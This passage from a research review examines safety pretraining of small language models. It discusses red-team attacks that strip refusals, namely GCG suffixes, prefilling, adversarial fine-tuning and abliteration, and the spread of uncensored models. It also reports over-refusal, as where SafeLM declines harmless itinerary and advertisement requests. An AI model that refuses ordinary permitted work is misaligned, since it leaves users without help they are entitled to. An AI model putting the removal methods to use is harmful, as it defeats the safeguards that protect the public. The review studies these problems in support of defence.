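Maini and colleagues inserted the marker at 3%, 5% and 10% of the positions in unsafe text, and 5% gave the lowest ASR. They also tested whether a developer could wait until instruction tuning to introduce it. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the ASR was about 30% for a model first trained on the marker during instruction tuning and about 8% for one trained on it since pretraining. They conclude that the marker has to be introduced early. However, the 8% appears to be the result for the full recipe, including the rewritten pages and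 refusals, whereas the other model had standard pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of introducing the marker early.

Users may leave SafeBeam out without bad intentions. The quick-start code on the base model's download page, locuslab's *safelm 1.7b*, loads the model with Transformers, a widely used library that also offers ordinary decoding methods. The model's file name includes terms for rephrasing, refusals and moral education, but not for the marker. locuslab offers the assistant version, *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, in the same way. For users who generate text by ordinary means, the ASR after harmless fine-tuning is 23.0%, not 8.3%.

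According to *Beyond Safe Data*, the marker is much less effective without SafeBeam because the SafeLM team placed it at random. A marker may come before the unsafe words it refers to, so the model doesn't learn to review what it has just written. The Tsinghua verdicts always come after the passage they apply to and work with ordinary decoding.

### When to begin

SafeLM's developers used the safety data from the start of pretraining. Many of the same researchers later varied the starting point in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten pages and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. Until then, the models learned only from pages rated safe. A fourth model, which the researchers call a 100% start, trained only on safe pages throughout. They ran the experiment with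 and without the marker.

They also compared SafeBeam with top-k sampling, a standard decoding method that draws each token at random from the most likely ones, here the top ten. The best starting point depended on the method.

| Test | Best start with top-k sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on GSM8K | About 20% | 0% |
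| Under GCG attack | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is an automated attack that searches for a string of characters, usually gibberish, to add to a harmful request so that the model is more likely to begin its answer with "Sure". SafeBeam worked best with an early start against ordinary harmful requests, but not against GCG, so even a developer who controls the decoding has to decide which threat matters more.

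With top-k sampling, the base model trained only on safe pages was the least safe. This agrees with the SafeLM ablation, where training on the same kind of data produced the highest attack success rate.

To investigate why SafeBeam works better when the safety data starts early, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell safe web pages from unsafe ones using only the model's internal activity. The classifier separated them better the earlier the safety data had started, especially when the data included the marker. SafeBeam relies on the model's predictions of the marker, so more training on the marker should help. For top-k sampling, the researchers suggest that safety behaviour may last longer if the model first learns general knowledge from safe text.

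They also acknowledge that the experiment varies the amount of safety data along with the timing, because a model that starts later trains on fewer rewritten pages and refusals. With SafeBeam, the amount alone could explain most of the results, since the model that started at 0% had the most practice with the marker. With top-k sampling, the 20% and 60% models were safer than the 0% model despite training on less safety data, so more is evidently not always better. But timing need not be the reason, since a model that received the smaller amount spread evenly from the beginning might have done just as well. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to hold the amount of safety data constant and vary only when it appears.

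The ASRs with top-k sampling are averages over five sets of replies from each model. The five sets show how much the results vary when the same model answers again, but not how much they would vary if the researchers repeated the pretraining, so small differences between starting points are uncertain.

For open weights, the top-k results are more useful, because a developer cannot count on downloaders to use SafeBeam. In those results, adding refusals to the data after 20% of pretraining worked at least as well as adding them from the first token, and even adding them at 60% produced a safer base model than training only on safe pages.

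### Two standard models with very different scores

The Tsinghua researchers also trained a standard base model, without safety verdicts, and tested it on JB-Completions, the SafeLM team's published set of harmful openings. *Beyond Safe Data* reports an ASR of 9.89% for this model. On the same benchmark, SafeLM's comparison model had scored 44.1%, and SafeLM itself had scored 11.6% even with SafeBeam. The Tsinghua team's standard model thus appears safer than SafeLM, which was pretrained for safety.

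One possible reason is that the Tsinghua model was trained on 100 billion tokens, a sixth as many as SafeLM. A less capable model is more likely to wander off the subject or repeat itself, and a judge would count such a reply as harmless. The Tsinghua model was somewhat weaker after instruction tuning, averaging 47.6% on six tests of general knowledge and language, compared with 51.7% for SafeLM. This difference alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 34 points.

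The training text also differed. The Tsinghua model was trained only on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. SafeLM's comparison model was trained on that collection plus programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. The added text contains many step-by-step explanations, which may have made the model more likely to continue an opening such as "To forge a prescription, start by".

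Differences in measurement might also explain the gap. In the SafeLM setup, the model wrote up to 256 tokens with top-k sampling, and HarmBench's own judge marked the replies. The Tsinghua researchers don't say which judge or decoding method they used for their 9.89% figure. Shorter replies would leave less room for harmful content, and always picking the most likely token might produce more repetition. For their attacks on finished assistants, they used GPT-5.4-mini as the judge and told it to count even vague or partial compliance. If they used the same judge here, it probably raised the ASR, which would make the low figure harder to explain.

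Test conditions can change scores a great deal, even among closely related experiments. Maini and colleagues found that a model trained only on the safest pages answered 34.6% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* reports a score of 6.0% for a model with nominally the same training data. TriviaQA has fixed answers, whereas a safety test also depends on someone's judgement of what counts as harmful.

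An absolute ASR from one laboratory is therefore a poor guide to how a model would score in another. Comparisons within a laboratory are more reliable, and they consistently show a lower ASR. SafeLM's pretraining reduced the base model's ASR by 35% with ordinary decoding and by 74% with SafeBeam. The Tsinghua verdicts reduced it by 70%, from 9.89% to 2.92%. But the number of harmful continuations prevented depends heavily on the starting ASR. Out of 100 harmful openings, SafeLM's pretraining prevented about 15 harmful continuations with ordinary decoding, while the Tsinghua method prevented seven in a setup where no method could have prevented more than ten.

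The SafeLM weights and the test openings are public, so other researchers could narrow the gap by running base models from both laboratories with the same decoding method and judge. They should also sort the harmless continuations into refusals, safe text and gibberish. A base model that continues "To forge a prescription, start by" with a warning about prison has avoided harm without refusing. The base-model ASR alone doesn't show whether a model learned this behavior from the refusals or from the rewritten pages.

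A safer base model does not always become a safer assistant, either. The Tsinghua researchers pretrained a model with safety verdicts, then gave it ordinary post-training without them. When they wrote the first 20 characters of a compliant reply for it (a prefilling attack), the model complied with 65.5% of harmful requests, compared with 64.2% for a model never trained on verdicts. When both phases included verdicts, the rate was 7.5%. The researchers attributed the lost benefit to the difference between the two kinds of training text. Verdicts are an unusual format, and ordinary refusals may carry over better because most post-training data also contains refusals. Still, an operator who trains an assistant from a safety-pretrained base model should not assume that the benefit will survive.

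### From small models to large ones

All SafeLM results come from models with 1.7 billion parameters, which are weak by current standards. They scored between 27% and 29% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%. The version trained on refusals and moral education solved 4.7% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 7.0% for the one trained on raw data. Models this weak could rarely give a criminal much useful help. Their ASRs measure how often they comply with harmful requests, and compliance matters more in a model that can fulfill those requests.

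Larger models might keep their later safety training better. A small model that can hardly do school mathematics may have to change a lot to learn it, and may lose more of its safety behaviour in the process. If so, the standard model's jump from 1.6% to 38.8% would overstate the danger for a large model, and early refusals would have less to prevent. Commercial developers also tend to do far more post-training than the SafeLM team, which fine-tuned its models only on example conversations. A large model might also learn more from the same refusal dialogues, because it is better at recognising what they have in common. The SafeLM experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities.

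The only results across several model sizes concern the Tsinghua verdicts. *Beyond Safe Data* tested models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters and found that including verdicts in both pretraining and post-training gave better protection at every size than including them in post-training alone. Among models trained on verdicts only in post-training, larger ones were much better at telling safe text from unsafe text, but within the range tested they did not catch up with models trained on verdicts in both stages. The researchers suggest that for larger models, adding verdicts to a later part of the pretraining data may be enough.

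A model with four billion parameters is still small, and giving a verdict is different from refusing. To find out whether the benefits of early refusals outweigh their drawbacks in a large model, a developer would have to pretrain two large models that differed only in the refusals, give both the same thorough post-training, and then fine-tune them on the kinds of harmless data operators use. The tests would also have to cover more specialised dangers, because SafeLM's definition of harm is general, and *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* notes that biological weapons and cyberattacks would probably need additional work.

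## Whether refusals survive deliberate removal

Fine-tuning on school mathematics can weaken a model's refusals by accident. Someone who has the weights can also remove the refusals on purpose, and in most published tests this works. Safety training during pretraining can make removal harder, but the resistance largely disappears once the attacker controls both further training and how the model is run.

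### Retraining a model to comply

*Beyond Safe Data* contains the clearest test. Its Tsinghua researchers studied Safety Reflection Pretraining, their method of inserting a safety verdict after each segment of pretraining text. They first tested it with the provider's two precautions, which were to mix a few of the model's original post-training examples into the fine-tuning data and to prompt the model to begin each reply with a verdict. They then dropped both to simulate an attacker who has the weights.

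| Fine-tuning data | ASR, provider in control | ASR, open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0% | 20.75% |
| Adversarial | 7% | 79.5% |

After adversarial fine-tuning of its open weights, the model complied with about four in five harmful requests. Adding a short hint to each verdict, linking one passage to the next, helped against attacks through the prompt but did not prevent the decline in refusals under open-weight fine-tuning.

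The 7% figure still supports part of the case for early training. With the provider in control, the researchers compared this model, which was trained on verdicts in both phases, with one that learned to give them only in post-training. Adversarial fine-tuning quickly erased the habit from the second model, but the habit lasted longer in the first. The researchers did not report this comparison for open weights, where an attack success rate of 79.5% leaves little room for early training to show an advantage.

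SafeLM did worse under the easier conditions, in which the researchers mixed some of its original post-training examples into the adversarial data. Its attack success rate rose above 75%, as did that of a model with standard pretraining, and still exceeded 60% with SafeBeam, SafeLM's special decoding method. The researchers give no figure for SafeLM without the added examples, but it would probably be no lower. The refusals in SafeLM's pretraining data mostly failed to withstand the attack, and this is the most direct evidence on whether pretrained refusals can.

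### Suppressing refusals without retraining

A simple edit to a model's internal activity can also suppress refusals while the model runs, with no further training. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested whether SafeLM's training data changed this effect. They used the original and edited versions of six SafeLM checkpoints, all trained as assistants, and of four other open models. They sent 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts to each of these 20 systems.

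ChatGPT-5 labelled each reply as a refusal or not. To check its labels, two people independently labelled 200 replies and agreed on 195. ChatGPT-5's labels had a correlation of about 0.98 with theirs.

| SafeLM pretraining data | Refusals of harmful prompts after the edit |
|---|---|
| Raw data | Fewer |
| Only the safest pages | Fewer |
| Safest and rewritten pages | Many lost, despite a high rate before |
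| Safest and rewritten pages, plus marker | Small change |
| Safest and rewritten pages, plus refusals | Smaller loss than without refusals |
| Full recipe | Minimal change |

Models trained on a combination of several kinds of safety data were the best at continuing to refuse after attempts to remove their refusals. Agnihotri and colleagues attribute this to how widely safety behaviour is spread through a model. A single edit may remove refusals if training taught only a narrow style of refusing, but it may miss some of what a model learned from more varied safety data.

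They also conclude that "refusal-only" training is especially easy to neutralise, but none of their checkpoints was trained that way. Both checkpoints with refusals in their pretraining data also had rewritten pages, and both resisted the edit comparatively well. In the closest available comparison, adding refusals to the rewritten pages reduced the damage, which suggests the opposite. Testing the claim would require pretraining a model on only raw data and refusals.

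The full recipe's lead may come partly from its assistant training. That checkpoint's file name refers to version 9 of an instruction-tuning mix, while the other five file names refer to version 4. If the names are accurate, the models differed in their assistant training as well as their pretraining.

Among the other open models, Llama 3.3 lost the most refusals and Qwen 3 lost none. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed low throughout. Several models classified their own replies poorly. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all replies to harmful prompts as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 counted as answers. An operator therefore cannot rely on a model to report that its safeguards have stopped working.

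### How much fifty prompts can establish

Each refusal rate in this study is based on 50 prompts. If a model refuses a share *p* of *n* prompts, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 25 refusals out of 50, this gives √(0.25/50), or about 7 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 14 points in each direction. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which works better for small samples. The counts are illustrations, not results from the study.

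| Refusals | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 of 50 | 50% | 37–63% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67–89% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79–96% |
| 450 of 500 | 90% | 87–92% |

A fall from 45 refusals to 25 is too large to attribute to the choice of prompts, but a fall from 45 to 40 might well be chance. Even so, sending the same prompts to both versions of a model makes the comparison somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. The study is therefore good evidence that some checkpoints lost many refusals, but its results are not precise enough to reliably rank the checkpoints that kept most of theirs.

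Agnihotri and colleagues report no error bars, citing the expense. Judging all 2,000 replies cost them about five dollars, so they could have afforded to judge a larger test, though generating more replies also takes computing time. More prompts would not show how much the results depend on a particular pretraining run, since the study includes only one checkpoint for each mixture.

Refusals from the full SafeLM recipe barely changed under this edit, but SafeLM complied with more than three-quarters of harmful requests after adversarial fine-tuning. Because attackers can choose their method, a developer who claims that refusals are durable has to report the result of the most effective attack, not an average over several.

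### Removing the knowledge instead

Knowledge filtering has held up much better against further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. They used a language model to compile a list of technical terms from 24,453 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data, and those with two or more went to a classifier that separated hazardous material from ordinary biology.

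They also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list caught. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology to avoid testing the models on dangerous instructions. They left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model got about 44% right and a filtered one 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. The filtered models scored at chance level in a different format that never showed them the options side by side. Filtering hardly changed their scores on general knowledge.

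The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier studies had undone other safeguards for open-weight models within several hundred steps or fewer. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up.

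Filtered models that withstood further training can still improve under it, but their performance remains well below that of the unfiltered model, according to O'Brien in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*. Casper made a stronger claim in a statement from the University of Oxford, saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. O'Brien's account fits the experiment better, since the attack consists of teaching the model the subject.

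Ten thousand steps may also not be a high barrier. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect an attacker's main difficulty to be finding good training material. The harmless test questions and papers they used had cost their creators more than $200,000, and dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

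A more immediate weakness is that filtered models can use information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a paper's abstract with each question, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences withstood attacks that combined supplied documents with further training.

The experiments also covered only one subject and only models that had not been trained as chat assistants. Multiple-choice scores are weak evidence of whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work. Adding protective text proved harder than removing hazardous text. Models that the researchers trained on deliberately false biology often did better on the hazardous questions.

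### Why refusals and missing knowledge fail differently

Unlike a model never trained on the relevant texts, a model that knows how a toxin works but declines to explain it can already produce both an answer and a refusal, so an attacker only has to make the answer more likely. The change carries over to new requests. The Tsinghua researchers, for instance, adversarially fine-tuned a model on one collection of harmful requests and tested it on another, and it complied with most of the new requests.

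The second model can become just as willing to answer and still lack the facts to answer correctly. An attacker has to teach it those facts, and text about one toxin may not supply the facts about another. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that the main difference is that a tendency to comply is a general way of responding that requires no precise information, whereas technical knowledge comes from a small part of the training data that a developer can find and remove.

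One test compared two models from the SafeLM project, one with standard pretraining and one whose developers had filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of the pretraining data. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to adversarial fine-tuning, and it was considerably more vulnerable to one kind of attack through the prompt. The test covered filtering without the rest of the SafeLM recipe, so it doesn't settle how well added refusals survive.

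Data filtering and refusals also have opposite weaknesses. A user can supply filtered-out knowledge by pasting a paper into the prompt, but a model trained to refuse may still decline to help. Filtering also works only for information that is hard to reconstruct from what remains. A model that can write a business letter can also write a threatening one, so a developer cannot remove the knowledge needed for extortion without making the model useless. For such requests, refusals and external filters are the main options, even though someone with the weights can easily bypass them.

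### What removal exposes in larger models

The consequences of removing refusals depend on what the model can do without them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured this for the safety organisation FAR.AI. They define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a released model and the same model without its safeguards. They estimate dangerous capability as

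accuracy × compliance rate

where accuracy is the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, and the compliance rate comes from a separate set of openly dangerous requests.

Suppose a small model answers 35% of the questions correctly and a large one 80%, and both comply with 5% of dangerous requests. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives scores of about 2% and 4%, so the models look almost equally safe. If removing the safeguards raises both compliance rates to 90%, the scores become about 32% and 72%. In this example, the same refusal rate hid more than twice as much capability in the large model.

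Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in two model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, across sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The gap was wider in larger models. They also found no sign in public documents that the developers of leading open-weight models had thoroughly tested their models with the safeguards removed.

The score is rough. A model that guessed on every four-option question would average 25% accuracy, so it would seem to have some dangerous capability if it complied with requests. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that knowledge and compliance are unrelated, although a model might comply mostly on subjects it knows little about.

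These measurements cover assistants with ordinary safety training. FAR.AI's summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, cautions that base models may need an adapted version of the tests. A useful experiment would run them on two large models that differ only in their pretrained refusals. If both models scored the same after their refusals were removed, the pretrained refusals would have added no protection against a capable attacker, even if the models behaved differently as released.

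### Does a little friction help?

A developer might accept all of these results and still want refusals in the base model, because even a weak safeguard can deter people who won't make an effort to get around it. Many people who ask a chatbot for help with fraud don't know how to retrain one, and some will give up when it refuses.

EleutherAI, one of the organisations behind the filtering research, is much less hopeful. Its blog post *Deep Ignorance* argues that suppressing knowledge through refusals could plausibly work only where people use a model through an interface its developer monitors.

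One person can remove a model's refusals and share the result, so other misusers don't have to do it themselves. This weakens the argument for friction. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, whose makers had deliberately removed safety behaviour. Other users had repackaged these as 8,164 compressed copies, many suitable for home computers. Deleting an original does not remove its copies, which are stored in other accounts and on other sites.

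Removing refusals has also become easier. After an automated tool appeared in late 2025, the number of new original modified models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. A model that resists removal in one experiment can still be modified, because only one contributor has to find a method that works. Qwen 3 lost no refusals in the test by Agnihotri and colleagues, but Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 80% of the modified models that 10a Labs traced to Chinese developers.

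The same survey nevertheless offers some support for the idea that inconvenience matters. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, rising to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth accelerated before the automated removal tool came out, around the time that Ollama, a service for installing models with a single command, matured. The evidence is only a match in timing, but it suggests that the effort of running a model deterred people more than the effort of removing its refusals.

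10a Labs classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, so demand for models without refusals does not directly measure misuse.

The available download figures do not show how many people were looking for a way around refusals, because they mix different kinds of model. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face by tracing how models and datasets derived from one another. Twenty-five had more than a million downloads each. The most popular, with over 19 million, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that its developer released without moderation. Many people will have downloaded it for unrelated projects, and automated systems can download the same model repeatedly.

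Some customers use uncensored models through web applications, without downloading anything. Lin and colleagues found 52 such applications, one of which reportedly has more than 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. On underground forums, experienced users also give newcomers instructions and scripts for building their own services.

Mistral's place at the top of the list suggests one way pretrained refusals could make a compliant model harder to obtain. The Mistral 7B base model refused only 15.6% of harmful requests in Yu and colleagues' test, so someone who wants a compliant model can start from it and skip the removal step. Someone starting from a base model that already refuses would have to remove the refusals first. This makes little difference while comparable base models without strong refusals remain available, and even less once someone uploads a modified copy.

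To test the friction argument directly, researchers would follow people after a refusal and record how many give up, rephrase the request or switch to another model. Counts of models and downloads don't include people who give up.

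## Refusals of harmless requests

Refusals that deter fraudsters can also turn away nurses, novelists and systems administrators when the model mistakes their harmless requests for harmful ones. Researchers understand fairly well how safety training after pretraining causes this over-refusal. They know much less about how refusals in the pretraining data affect it, and the published measurements conflict.

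### How refusal examples teach the wrong cue

In an early study, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model, on 20,000 general instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 harmful ones with safe replies, most of them refusals. A few hundred of these safety examples, about 3% of the data, made the model much safer, but with more, it began to refuse safe requests that resembled harmful ones.

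Bianchi and colleagues tested for overcautious replies with 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. Some contain a word with two meanings ("shoot a photo"), a figure of speech ("kill time") or a harmless target, such as weeds in a garden. Their appendix reports that a model trained with 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of its training data, gave overcautious replies to more than half of the prompts. Its scores on general tests of knowledge and helpfulness hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed the problem.

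One proposed cause of these refusals is lexical overfitting. If the training examples pair words like "kill" and "steal" with refusals, and few show the same words in requests that should be answered, the model can predict the refusals from the words or topic alone, without taking into account what the person wants.

A single word can affect whether a model refuses a harmless request. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) replaced one word in each of a set of harmless prompts that eight assistants had wrongly refused, using a synonym with no association with harm. The requests kept their meaning, but refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that had played no part in the refusal changed the rate by at most two points. The researchers also added one alarming, irrelevant word to the end of harmless prompts that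 Qwen 3.5 4B almost never refused. The refusal rate was 37 points higher than when they added a neutral word, and in nearly all of these refusals the model treated the added word as part of the request.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer a mathematical account of why refusals spread. Suppose a model trains on a harmful request *x* paired with a refusal *y*. The probability that it gives the same refusal to another request *x′* then changes roughly in proportion to the similarity between the two requests:

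Δ*P*(*y* | *x′*) ∝ *K*(*x′*, *x*)

Here *K* measures how similarly small changes to the model's weights affect its outputs for the two requests. When *K* is high, learning to refuse one request makes the model more likely to refuse the other. In a sample of 25 prompts of each kind, Lu and colleagues found that *K* was high between harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes, and that it stayed about the same throughout safety training. They conclude that the model acquired the similarity in pretraining. Refusals of both kinds of request rose together, and partway through training the model assigned a probability of about 10% to refusing even ordinary requests, such as describing how a hurricane forms.

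### The stock sentence and the reason

A typical safety example opens with a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then gives a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested the two parts separately. They fine-tuned several base models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the form of the replies to the harmful ones. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

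| Form of the safety replies | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Harmful MaliciousInstruct requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% |
| Reason, then stock refusal | 60% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80% | 5% |

The model trained on stock refusals with reasons declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, citing potential harm. The model trained on reasons alone gave instructions for the balloon. When asked how to blow up a house, it withheld help without using a stock refusal, replying that this was illegal and dangerous.

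Kim and Kim also tested whether the model associates the stock sentence with particular words. They chose five words and added the sentence only to replies about one of them at a time, then sent the model 50 harmless requests containing each word. With the sentence attached to "shoot", the model answered 72% of the harmless "shoot" requests, compared with 88% when no reply contained the sentence. For "kill", the rate fell from 82% to 76%, a difference of only three requests. For "money", it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the sentence was attached to any of the other words. Adding the sentence evidently makes the model somewhat less likely to answer harmless requests in general, as well as those containing specific words.

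The refusal dialogues in SafeLM's pretraining data decline first and explain afterwards, the order that did worst in this experiment. But their reasons are meant to address the particular request, and the moral-education articles give reasons without refusing anything. The pretraining data also contain a vast amount of ordinary text that uses words like "kill" and "shoot" harmlessly, as in killing weeds or shooting photographs. Kim and Kim's results come from fine-tuning on a few hundred safety examples, so they don't show which of these influences is strongest over 600 billion tokens of pretraining.

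### Measurements of pretrained refusals

Maini and colleagues tested their own models on 300 harmless requests from PHTest, a set of prompts on controversial or harmful-sounding subjects. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals, and the team counted both kinds of refusal as over-refusal. They conclude that safety pretraining does not seem to reduce helpfulness, and in one caption they write that it improves helpfulness. In the introduction, however, they acknowledge "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal".

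Both statements could describe a difference too small to measure reliably. If two models each refuse about 10% of 300 prompts, the 95% interval for the difference between them extends almost five percentage points in each direction, so an increase of three points could easily go unnoticed.

The choice of test matters too. Lu and colleagues gave several models safety training in the style of Bianchi and colleagues and sent them harmless prompts from different collections. The same model could look moderately or extremely overcautious:

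| Test | Harmless prompts | Origin of the prompts | Refused by Qwen 2.5 7B | Refused by Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHTest | 3,269 | Automatic generator, verified with GPT-4 | 20% | 15% |
| XSTest | 250 | Handwritten, verified by experts | 34% | 21% |
| OR-Bench | 1,319 | Language model, starting from harmful words | 66% | 41% |

A third, smaller model also refused the fewest prompts on PHTest, though by a narrow margin. A model that does well on PHTest may therefore still refuse many OR-Bench requests. Maini and colleagues report no results for OR-Bench or XSTest.

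*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* tested models on requests from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions not designed to sound harmful. With ordinary sampling, models that received the rewritten pages and refusals from the start, or after 20% of pretraining, complied slightly more often than those that received them later or not at all. With SafeBeam decoding, an earlier start led to modestly more refusals. When the early-start models did answer under SafeBeam, their answers were more often helpful, perhaps because these models had learned to place the unsafe-content marker more accurately.

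However, the study included no model trained on raw web text, so it cannot show that SafeLM is as helpful as a model with standard pretraining. It can only show that adding refusals and rewritten pages did not reduce helpfulness compared with training only on safe pages. The early-start models also did slightly better on general tests, so their higher compliance might reflect broader knowledge rather than better judgement about what to refuse.

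*Beyond Safe Data*, a paper from Tsinghua researchers, did find a drawback. The researchers compared the finished SafeLM assistant with two of their own, one with standard pretraining and one trained on safety verdicts. GPT-5.4-mini judged the replies to 300 Alpaca requests, using the SafeLM team's instructions for recognising over-refusal. The researchers also ran IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit rules about the form of its reply.

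| Measure | SafeLM | Standard model | Model with safety verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness on harmless requests | 88.66% | 93.67% | 96.00% |
| Strict IFEval score | 13.12% | 27.36% | 28.10% |
| Replies preferred to a reference model's | 38.00% | 23.33% | 22.33% |

The paper attributes SafeLM's lower scores on the first two measures to severe over-refusal and gives two examples. One user asked for an itinerary for a trip to Japan, written in a Shakespearean style without commas. SafeLM declined, saying that commas were inappropriate in a Shakespearean style and that the style was culturally inappropriate for a trip to Japan. Another user asked for an advertisement, in JSON, for a more comfortable diaper. SafeLM said it couldn't help promote products, especially ones for children.

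Neither request contains an alarming word, so the simplest form of lexical overfitting doesn't explain these refusals. Both contain an unusual formatting rule. A small model that can't follow such a rule may refuse because refusals are easy to produce, then give a reason because the refusals in its training data usually included one. If so, these refusals come from incompetence as much as caution, like many of the refusals from older base models.

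### How much of the cost comes from pretraining

The Tsinghua comparison is good evidence that the released SafeLM assistant refuses some requests it should answer. It is much weaker evidence that refusals in the pretraining data cause this, because the models also differed in other ways.

SafeLM's assistant training took its general conversations from UltraChat, while the Tsinghua team's standard model was trained on part of Tulu 3, which includes the same safety examples in different proportions. Bianchi and colleagues had shown that the proportion of safety examples in fine-tuning can by itself cause over-refusal. SafeLM's larger and more varied pretraining data may explain why the judge preferred its replies more often even though it was less helpful on the over-refusal measure.

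The IFEval result is especially hard to attribute to refusals. If SafeLM followed format rules as well as the standard model and lost points only by refusing, it would have to refuse about half of the requests that the standard model handles correctly to score 13.12% instead of 27.36%. On Alpaca, at most about 11% of its replies were refusals. SafeLM may refuse requests with format rules much more often, as the two examples suggest, but it may also have had less practice with such rules from UltraChat than the other models had from Tulu 3.

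The difference in helpfulness is a more plausible measure of over-refusal, but it is small: 15 requests out of 300. Treating the two sets of replies as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 9.5 percentage points.

Maini and colleagues' own comparison is better controlled, since their models had almost identical assistant training. Agnihotri and colleagues also saw few refusals of harmless prompts from their six SafeLM assistants. Together, these results make it unlikely that pretraining greatly increases such refusals, at least for a model of this size on the kinds of request tested. An increase of a few percentage points remains quite possible.

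A fairly cheap experiment could help show whether the pretraining data or the assistant training causes these refusals. Researchers could train SafeLM's base model and its counterpart built on raw data separately on UltraChat and Tulu 3. If the two SafeLM versions refused more Alpaca, XSTest and OR-Bench requests than the two standard versions, the cause would be the pretraining data. If refusals depended mainly on which assistant dataset a model had learned from, the cause would be the assistant training. The distinction matters little to someone who uses the finished assistant, but an operator starting from the base model needs to know which problems come with it.

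### Reducing false refusals

Several recent methods substantially reduce over-refusal with little loss of safety. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned base models on 1,800 general instructions and 200 harmful ones, placing an assessment of each harmful request before the refusal. Llama 2 70B then answered 96% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 64% after the same training without assessments, and its safety scores stayed about the same. This result agrees with Kim and Kim's finding that a refusal does less damage when it comes after the reason. Assessments written by GPT-4 worked better than those the models wrote themselves.

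Before safety training, Lu and colleagues train the model to represent harmful requests and harmless look-alikes differently, so that learning to refuse the harmful ones has less effect on the harmless ones. With this extra step, Qwen 2.5 7B's refusals on OR-Bench fell from 66% to 29%, and Llama 3 8B's from 41% to 15%. The share of harmful requests they handled safely fell by only one or two points. Results on XSTest also improved, but they are weaker evidence because the extra step used XSTest prompts. But Llama's score on a set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%, and a judge preferred its replies slightly less often than those of the model without the extra step.

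A third approach leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) is based on the observation that when a model is about to refuse, words that would begin a real answer are often still among its likely choices. The method uses an extreme system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to identify the words the model tends to use when refusing, then adjusts their probabilities to suit the request. The researchers did not test it on models with 70 billion parameters or more. Like SafeBeam, it helps only if the person running the model uses it.

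These experiments started from models that, unlike SafeLM, had not been deliberately taught to refuse during pretraining, so the methods may work less well on SafeLM. An operator can write better safety examples for fine-tuning, but these won't delete the refusals the base model has already learned. Lu and colleagues' method also depends on separating the two kinds of request before the model learns to refuse, but SafeLM began learning to refuse in pretraining. The original developer has more options. It could remove the stock sentences from the refusal dialogues, or put them after the reasons, and then test whether the model still resists harmful requests after benign fine-tuning.

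### Why a small error rate matters

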